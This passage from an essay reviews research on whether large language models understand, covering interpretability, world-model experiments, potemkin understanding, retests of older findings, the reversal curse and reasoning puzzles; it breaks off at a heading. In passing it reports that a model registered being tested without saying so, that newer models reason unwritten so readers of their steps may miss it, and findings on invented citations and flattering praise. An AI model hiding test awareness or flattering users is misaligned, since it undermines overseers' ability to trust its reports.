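Whether findings like these amount to understanding depends on what understanding is. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

At the first level, a model connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and only the bridge itself activated it fully. The feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

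The second level is knowledge of how the world happens to be. A model might complete "Michael Jordan is a" with "basketball player" because those words are likely to come next, or because it has connected its representation of the man with its representation of the profession. The Dallas experiment is good evidence of this kind of connection, since Dallas could have been in another state and the model had to learn that it is in Texas. Beckmann and Queloz also count tracking changes in the world as part of this level, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

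At the third level, a model learns a principle that unites many facts, so it no longer has to memorise them. The evidence comes from grokking, in which a network that has seemed only to memorise its training examples through a long period of training quite suddenly begins to get new ones right. Networks that make this change usually become simpler inside, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list.

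There is limited evidence that chat models learn general principles. Grokking shows that training can produce one, but researchers have studied it mostly in small networks trained on a single narrow task, such as a kind of arithmetic, so it doesn't show how often chat models do the same. Claude, for instance, adds numbers by combining an estimate with a lookup table rather than applying one general rule.

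That combination illustrates the main difference Beckmann and Queloz see between models and people. People prefer a single principle that covers every case, whereas a model runs many kinds of mechanism at once and keeps crude shortcuts alongside better methods, as in the Dallas graph. A model's right answer is therefore a less reliable sign that its next one will be right, because a shortcut may have produced it. The difference is probably one of degree, since people don't always follow a single principle either, as the soup that was not on the stove showed.

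### Who did what to whom

A brain-imaging study found another difference between models and people. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (eLife, 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those in a set shared most of their words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", so readers could tell who brought what only from the word order.

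For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They did the same with several computational representations of the sentences, then calculated how well each set of similarities matched the brain's. Over all 5,778 pairs, every method matched to some extent, and transformers did no better than averaging the numbers for the individual words. The earlier study *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) also found that the resemblance between models and brains comes mainly from word meanings.

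The 918 pairs within the six sets were a harder test, because vocabulary was little help. The correlations below are for the brain's language areas.

| Representation | How it treats a sentence | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | Ignores word order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | One list of numbers for the whole sentence | −0.045 |
| Graph | A web of concepts and their relations | 0.047 |
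| Hybrid | A separate list of numbers for each role, such as doer or recipient | 0.070 |
| People's ratings | Judgements of how similar two sentences are | About 0 |

The word average does badly because it treats sentences with swapped roles as nearly identical, while the brain does not. Transformers make the same mistake to a lesser degree. Fodor and colleagues predicted how the word average, the transformers and the hybrid would rank, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance.

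*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) supports the narrow claim that the transformers it tested arrange sentences differently from the brain. It doesn't show that language models can't tell who did what to whom. None of the five transformers behind the average is a chat assistant. The hybrid, which matched the brain best, used GPT-4 to label the roles in each sentence, so a language model supplied the information that the transformers seemed to lack. A transformer's list of numbers may also contain information about roles that contributes little to the overall similarity of two lists. The ratings in the last row came from people, who certainly know a director from a piece of equipment. If their judgements don't correlate with the brain data, a low correlation can't be a sign of failing to understand.

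### How much a trace captures

Lindsey and colleagues say that Anthropic's tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published the successes, so their examples don't show how often Claude works through an intermediate step or a shared concept.

The method also doesn't explain attention, which it copies from the original model. In the French example, the features for "opposite" change small to large mostly by altering where the model attends, so the graph can't show how this central step of the computation happens.

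Some researchers now think the replacement model was unnecessary. Researchers built one because they believed individual neurons mix unrelated things, and Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assumed this in August, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Two months later Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He examined neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks many apparent mixtures are a single function that has branched out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain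 "iy".

He warns that the 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one accepts as a single thing. Other work from November 2026 partly supports him:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as at what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
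- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the main groups of neurons of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some really did have several.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% as a limit and tested 23 open models. Within each of the four families of conventional design, larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every neuron has a clear label. The reply does not test the 90% figure.

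A neuron's single job may concern a word rather than a concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. By their measure this neuron is consistent, since it always contributes the same thing. But the two cases share only a name, which makes the neuron a strong example for the view that models handle only words. The dispute is about how easily people can read a network, and a readable network could contain concepts, surface patterns or both.

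The Dallas, language and addition results do not depend on who is right, because the decisive tests altered Claude itself and changed its answers. If neurons are readable, researchers could repeat those tests without relying on an approximate copy of the model.

### After complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team has given up complete explanation of models as its main goal. In December 2026 Lindsey, the first author of the 2025 study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. A more urgent reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its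 written steps may miss more of its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to include what matters. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

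Training rewards these descriptions for helping the second copy, not directly for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. A description also gives less information than a graph. It might indicate that the model is representing Texas halfway through the Dallas question, but researchers would still have to replace that representation with one of California to learn whether the answer depends on it.

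## Right answers from inconsistent concepts in street maps and definitions

Tracing examines one answer at a time. It can show that a model linked Dallas to Austin through Texas, but not whether its answers about other cities are consistent with each other. Having a concept means using it consistently, so researchers can also look for concepts by collecting many answers and checking them for contradictions. Some have done this with small networks trained on routes, board games or orbits, and others with chat assistants that had to define a term and then use it. In both cases, systems that did very well on the obvious test gave contradictory answers.

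### Directions without a map

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. They generated millions of routes from records of New York taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each route was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw the map and learned only to predict the next direction.

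The networks produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time when given pairs of intersections that did not occur together in the training data. One network, trained only on shortest routes, found the shortest route in 97% of cases. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' internal activity more than 90% of the time.

A system can pass checks like these without having learned the map, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two positions may allow the same moves for a long time before the difference between them matters, so a good test has to look several steps ahead.

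The researchers devised two such tests. The first compares two routes that bring the taxi to the same corner with the same destination still ahead. The network should accept the same continuations after both routes, because the streets from that corner are the same. If it doesn't, it is treating one place as two. The second test compares routes to different corners. Some continuations are possible from only one of the two corners, and the network should accept them only there. A network that fails this test is treating two places as one.

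They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The probability of a replacement was the same at each step. They did all this with networks trained on three kinds of route.

| Training routes | Same corner: passed | Different corners: continuations told apart | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour per step | Valid trips, 10% chance per step |
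|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | About 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, at most about a third of trips would meet one. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, so most of the trips that met a detour must have failed.

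To show the inconsistency, the researchers reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets that left an intersection in a different direction from the one on their label, and streets that would have to pass above others. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes the network as "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so random errors would not explain the network's map.

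These incoherent maps explain the trouble with detours less well than Vafa and colleagues suggest. The map they print in the body of the paper comes from the network trained on random routes, and 97% of that network's trips were valid even with a 50% chance of a detour at every step. Training probably explains much of the difference between this network and one trained on shortest routes. Shortest routes include no examples of a taxi off course, whereas strange turns are common on random routes.

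The same-corner scores also depend on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as accepted by the network. The researchers set it at 1%, and a pair of routes failed if even one sampled continuation was accepted after one route and rejected after the other. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-route network passed 79% of the time instead of about half, and it still told different corners apart almost perfectly. The other two networks did badly on at least one of the tests whatever the threshold. I think these results show that a network can give near-perfect directions with a very poor map, and that how poor the map is depends heavily on which routes the network learned from.

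### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT, the network from which researchers could read the position on the board, is the best-known case on the other side. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the board, not just on the previous move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network, which has 25 million weights, still picks a legal move more than 99% of the time.

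The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler way. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas researchers had been trying to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Once they trained probes to detect "mine" and "yours", a very simple probe was enough, and equally simple edits to the network's activity changed which moves it predicted. A system can have a usable concept that isn't the one researchers first look for. Other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

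A known weakness of probes is that they may compute the answer themselves from whatever the network gives them. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a student at MIT, checked for this. He had trained a network on small programs that steer a robot, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the network's activity. Jin then changed what the instructions meant to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which suggests that the network itself was tracking the robot.

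Researchers still disagree about how Othello-GPT works out the position. A person would take the previous position and apply the same rule for flipping discs everywhere on the board. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* instead found evidence of many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes one form such a rule can take: in a given direction from a given square, a certain number of discs need flipping before you reach a disc of the other side. The interim report could not rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure.

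A commenter on that report replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. This has some merit, because a game can last 60 moves and the network's eight layers give it too few steps of computation to update the board one move at a time.

The two tests from Manhattan bear on this dispute because they measure whether a network's answers are consistent, not how it produces them. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two versions of Othello-GPT. When different openings led to the same position, the version trained on synthetic games gave the same continuations 98% of the time, and detours hardly affected it. The version trained on championship games scored 0% on the same test, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of a detour. Both versions had looked equally good on the older checks. Champions play only a small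 share of the legal moves, much as a taxi on the shortest route uses only a small share of the streets. If the local-rules account is correct for the synthetic version, many local rules together can behave almost exactly like one coherent board.

### Good orbits and bad gravity

A network can also have a concept that works well for one task and is little use for any other. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

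$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where F is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the law also applies to falling apples and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the forces Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the force acting on each planet. If the network already represented masses and distances, learning to predict the force should have been easy.

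It wasn't. The predicted forces were poor, and software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample it was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. The software was not to blame. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true state of each system, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

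The paper reports something similar for Othello. When the researchers trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong position that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept about as much of the board as it needed for the next move. This is consistent with the earlier success in reading the board, since a probe looks for information anywhere in the network, while this test reveals what the network relies on when it learns something new.

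Partial knowledge of the board was still useful. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. This fits the philosopher Ben Levinstein's middle position, reported in Communications of the ACM, that language models have "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work" but also use shallower rules of thumb.

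*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to how the experiment presented the data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are no more alike than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system, so it has to learn which positions are close together. The network had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have computed a force that depends on them.

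Liu and colleagues gave their network plain coordinates instead, and added a little noise during training so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. A probe could then recover the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, which suggests that the network had learned something like Kepler's description. When they limited the network's input to the last two positions, probes recovered the ellipses less accurately but the force almost perfectly.

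So the original failure was partly a matter of design, but I don't think the reply shows that networks readily discover Newton's law. The researchers chose a task that practically requires the force, because two positions give a planet's speed and direction, and predicting the third then depends only on how sharply the force bends the path. They also only read the force out of the network, and did not alter it to see whether the predictions changed. Their orbits were simpler, with a sun of fixed mass. The network with the longer view predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force, so Kepler's concept is the better one to learn if a network only has to predict orbits.

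### From small networks to chat assistants

All these networks are small, and each learned from a single kind of data. A chat assistant learned from both street guides and physics textbooks, so its failures and successes might be quite different. There is a little direct evidence about chat assistants.

In the Manhattan paper, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether various further clues were possible. Its answers matched in only 21% of the situations. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 53%. These are bad results for a puzzle with so little to keep track of, though the models are now several generations old.

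In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of newer models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with a number for ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. The numbers were the force of gravity, but the models weren't told this. The masses stay the same within a solar system, so the right answer is a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and writing out 450 correct numbers tests long arithmetic as much as physics. Still, any of these models can state Newton's law when asked, so their failure to use it here looks like a different problem from that of the small network, which had never been given the law.

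### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap between stating a concept and using it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

Their argument starts from exams, which can ask only a few questions about each concept. This is usually enough, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question will expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can answer every keystone question correctly and still lack the concept.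 The researchers call a wrong answer from such a model a "potemkin."

Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example from poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a short poem. In the version they print, the other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word has to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

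To measure how common this is, the researchers used a definition as the keystone and counted errors only for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers about correctly defined concepts}}{\text{all answers about correctly defined concepts}}$$

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the analogy; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

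The paper doubles the error rate for recognising examples so that guessing, which gets half of the questions wrong, scores 1. Its overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that models got about 28% of these questions wrong, not 55%. The table gives plain error rates for all three tasks.

| Model | Recognising: wrong | Producing: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
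| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Errors like these could come from a mistaken idea that a model applies consistently, or from having no settled idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then judge its own answers in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time.

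The reasoning models did less well on another automatic test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, including some they had deliberately spoiled. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Grades differed from the expected grade in 31% of cases overall, 33% for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper calls its rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that grades a correct answer as wrong has also misunderstood something. But that holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, and a careless slip in the arithmetic would also count.

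### How much of this is misunderstanding

Some errors have little to do with the concept. In the production task, a model might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity", or invent a game in which every payoff is a different number. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of its production tasks in game theory, yet it recognised game-theory examples correctly 82% of the time. The extra conditions are a more likely reason for its failures than not knowing what a Nash equilibrium is. Each model also had only nine of these tasks, so a score for one model in one subject means little.

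The psychological examples have the opposite problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when producing or editing examples of biases, but it got about 31% of the recognition questions wrong. Those questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Sensible people differ on whether a stranger's complaint about a partner counts as catastrophising.

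GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so its mistake in the poem can't be explained by models processing tokens rather than sounds, though this may make rhyme and metre hard for them. It had the definition and the relevant fact but did not combine them when it filled in the blank. GPT-4 did much the same with the deck of 543 club cards.

People can also define concepts they can't use. Many students can recite what a Nash equilibrium is but fail to find one in an exam, and most people who can describe a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that their tasks are not too hard, and give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But they did not give the tasks to any people, so the human error rates are unknown. This matters more than it would in an ordinary benchmark, because if people often define a concept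 correctly and then misapply it, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that does the same is not failing in an especially inhuman way.

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to recognise several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions, which suggests that the problem is not just a badly chosen keystone. I find the self-contradictions the most convincing part of the study. When a model produces a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one, it has made a mistake somewhere, and showing this requires no comparison with humans and no outside judge of what counts as a bias.

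The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. There seems to be no published rerun on the models of 2026, and separate evidence would be needed to show whether failures of this kind persist in newer models. Within the study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and its error rate in recognising game-theory examples was about 9%, compared with about 24% for V3. But R1 was worse than V3 at editing and no better at producing examples.

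## Fifty published findings retested on newer models

The models that could define a rhyme scheme but not complete one came out in 2024 and early 2025, and many failures documented in models of that age have since faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) measured how many by repeating the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to the Russian magazine TechInsider.

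### When a finding counts as expired

For each finding, Queen and Zou measured the effect in the newer models and fitted a trend line to show how it changed with release date. They then compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper:

$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if e is 0.2 or less.

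One of the 50 findings dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. 55% of the works did not exist. If the effect is the share of invented citations, this finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%. It has expired. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation. Some other models still do, but the verdict depends on the trend, and a few models can lag far behind it.

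| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in other bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse; two-hop questions; instructions spread over several turns; inventing names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
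| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Rating one's own output too highly; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the expired findings concern things a model could not do, while those that lasted mainly concern what it favours. But only three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened. One finding about preferences also reversed. Models once favoured abstracts written by AI, but the trend now runs the other way.

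According to TechInsider, findings that no longer hold in newer models lasted about 16 months on average. That average leaves out every finding that still holds, so a typical finding will last longer. About 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the behavior, but took more than three years to stop stereotyping Black women as "resilient".

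That is still fast compared with academic publishing. In a blog post about the retest, Stephen Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. Its authors tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), thinks new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

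An error can also do harm long after the best models have stopped making it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations. The people who wrote those papers had only older models, so the estimate is compatible with the retest, but the invented citations remain in the literature.

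### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a sentence in one order, such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", often cannot answer a question that needs the other order, such as "Who was the first woman in space?"

Researchers trained GPT-3 further on short statements about invented people, so that the facts could not have appeared in its earlier training. One statement was "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The new training text gave 30 facts in this form, each in 30 wordings. When a new prompt contained the description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the prompt contained the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. With 30 other facts, which put the name first, it scored 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse, where it gave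 the right name no higher probability than a name picked at random. The training text also included a third group of facts in both orders, from which the model could have learned that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them. When they then asked about the parents it had identified, it named the child 33% of the time. These figures understate the gap, because the second test left out the pairs GPT-4 had got wrong in the first.

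This looked like strong evidence that models handle words without ideas. Anyone who understands the sentence about Tereshkova knows that it describes one woman in two ways, and can get from either description to the other. The models seemed to have learned only that certain words follow certain others.

The same paper contains the best evidence against that reading. When "A is B" was in the prompt, GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A". So it could use the idea of identity, and the failure was with facts it had learned in training. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict B from A attaches information about B to A but doesn't reward attaching information about A to B. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

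Later work supports the idea that the training task is partly responsible. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversals by training a model on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They explain that more text doesn't fix the problem because a few facts appear constantly while most appear rarely, so many appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

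Reasoning models can partly work around the reversal curse. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them before answering. The model did well when it could reach the answer through a chain of other facts. When it had to reverse a fact directly, it proposed candidates and checked each against the facts it had learned. It scored far above chance this way, but well below its score with the facts in the prompt, because its checks were unreliable. The reversal curse can therefore weaken in a test even though the model still stores its facts in one direction.

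### Changing the numbers in school arithmetic

Two studies by researchers at Apple made the best-known case that language models imitate reasoning. Queen and Zou include neither study in their examples of expired or weakened findings, but both have drawn detailed replies.

The first study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. It turned them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The steps needed for the answer stayed the same, but 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had been in the models' training text. They hypothesised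 that models copy reasoning steps from that text and cannot reason logically.

A further test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes one of these problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, since small ones count too, but a model may subtract 5 and answer 185 if it uses every number given. Such clauses reduced performance by up to 65%.

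Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the first test on 20 of the open models. Because a question and its 50 variants are equally hard for the same reasons, they did not treat 50 wrong answers to one template as 50 independent pieces of evidence. On this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. For 5 of those 8, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

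They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh's team had meant to match the originals. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

An extra digit in any number raises γ by about 1. The kiwi problem, which uses 44, 58 and 5, has a γ of about 4.1, and adding a zero to the end of each number would raise it to 7.1. Taking γ into account removed half of the significant drops that remained. People also find long multiplication harder, and getting it wrong is weak evidence that they don't understand the problem.

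The reply weakens the case but does not refute it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect, so many of the 12 models without a significant change may still have had a small one. Most models did worse on the new versions, which also needs explaining, although larger numbers would tend to lower every model's score. Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the biggest drops.

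Those drops are real, but they separate models from people less sharply than they seem to. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. They knew what sheep and captains are, but had learned from school that every number in a problem is there for a reason. A model trained on school problems could easily pick up the same habit.

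### Puzzles with a thousand moves

The second Apple study was *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose length they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

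The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Close to that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. This result seemed the most damaging, since following a known procedure requires no discovery.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He later described the paper as partly a joke and admitted it contained mistakes, but two of its points were important. First, the models had to write out every move, so a long solution could exceed the permitted length, yet they could still write a correct program to print the moves for 15 discs. Second, the original study had marked models wrong for not solving the larger versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, even though those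 versions had no solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers split the solution into shorter stages. The earlier river result therefore came from an error in the test, while the limit on length explains only part of the Hanoi result.

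Much of the rest could be ordinary slips. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n right is $p^n$. At 99.9% per move, it would complete the ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time, and at 99% almost never. A model that understands the rules but makes a mistake every few hundred moves could therefore show a sudden collapse in its score. Agents in 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a long series of steps does not generally make them fail. They can also run programs and check their work, which the puzzle tests did not allow.

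### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

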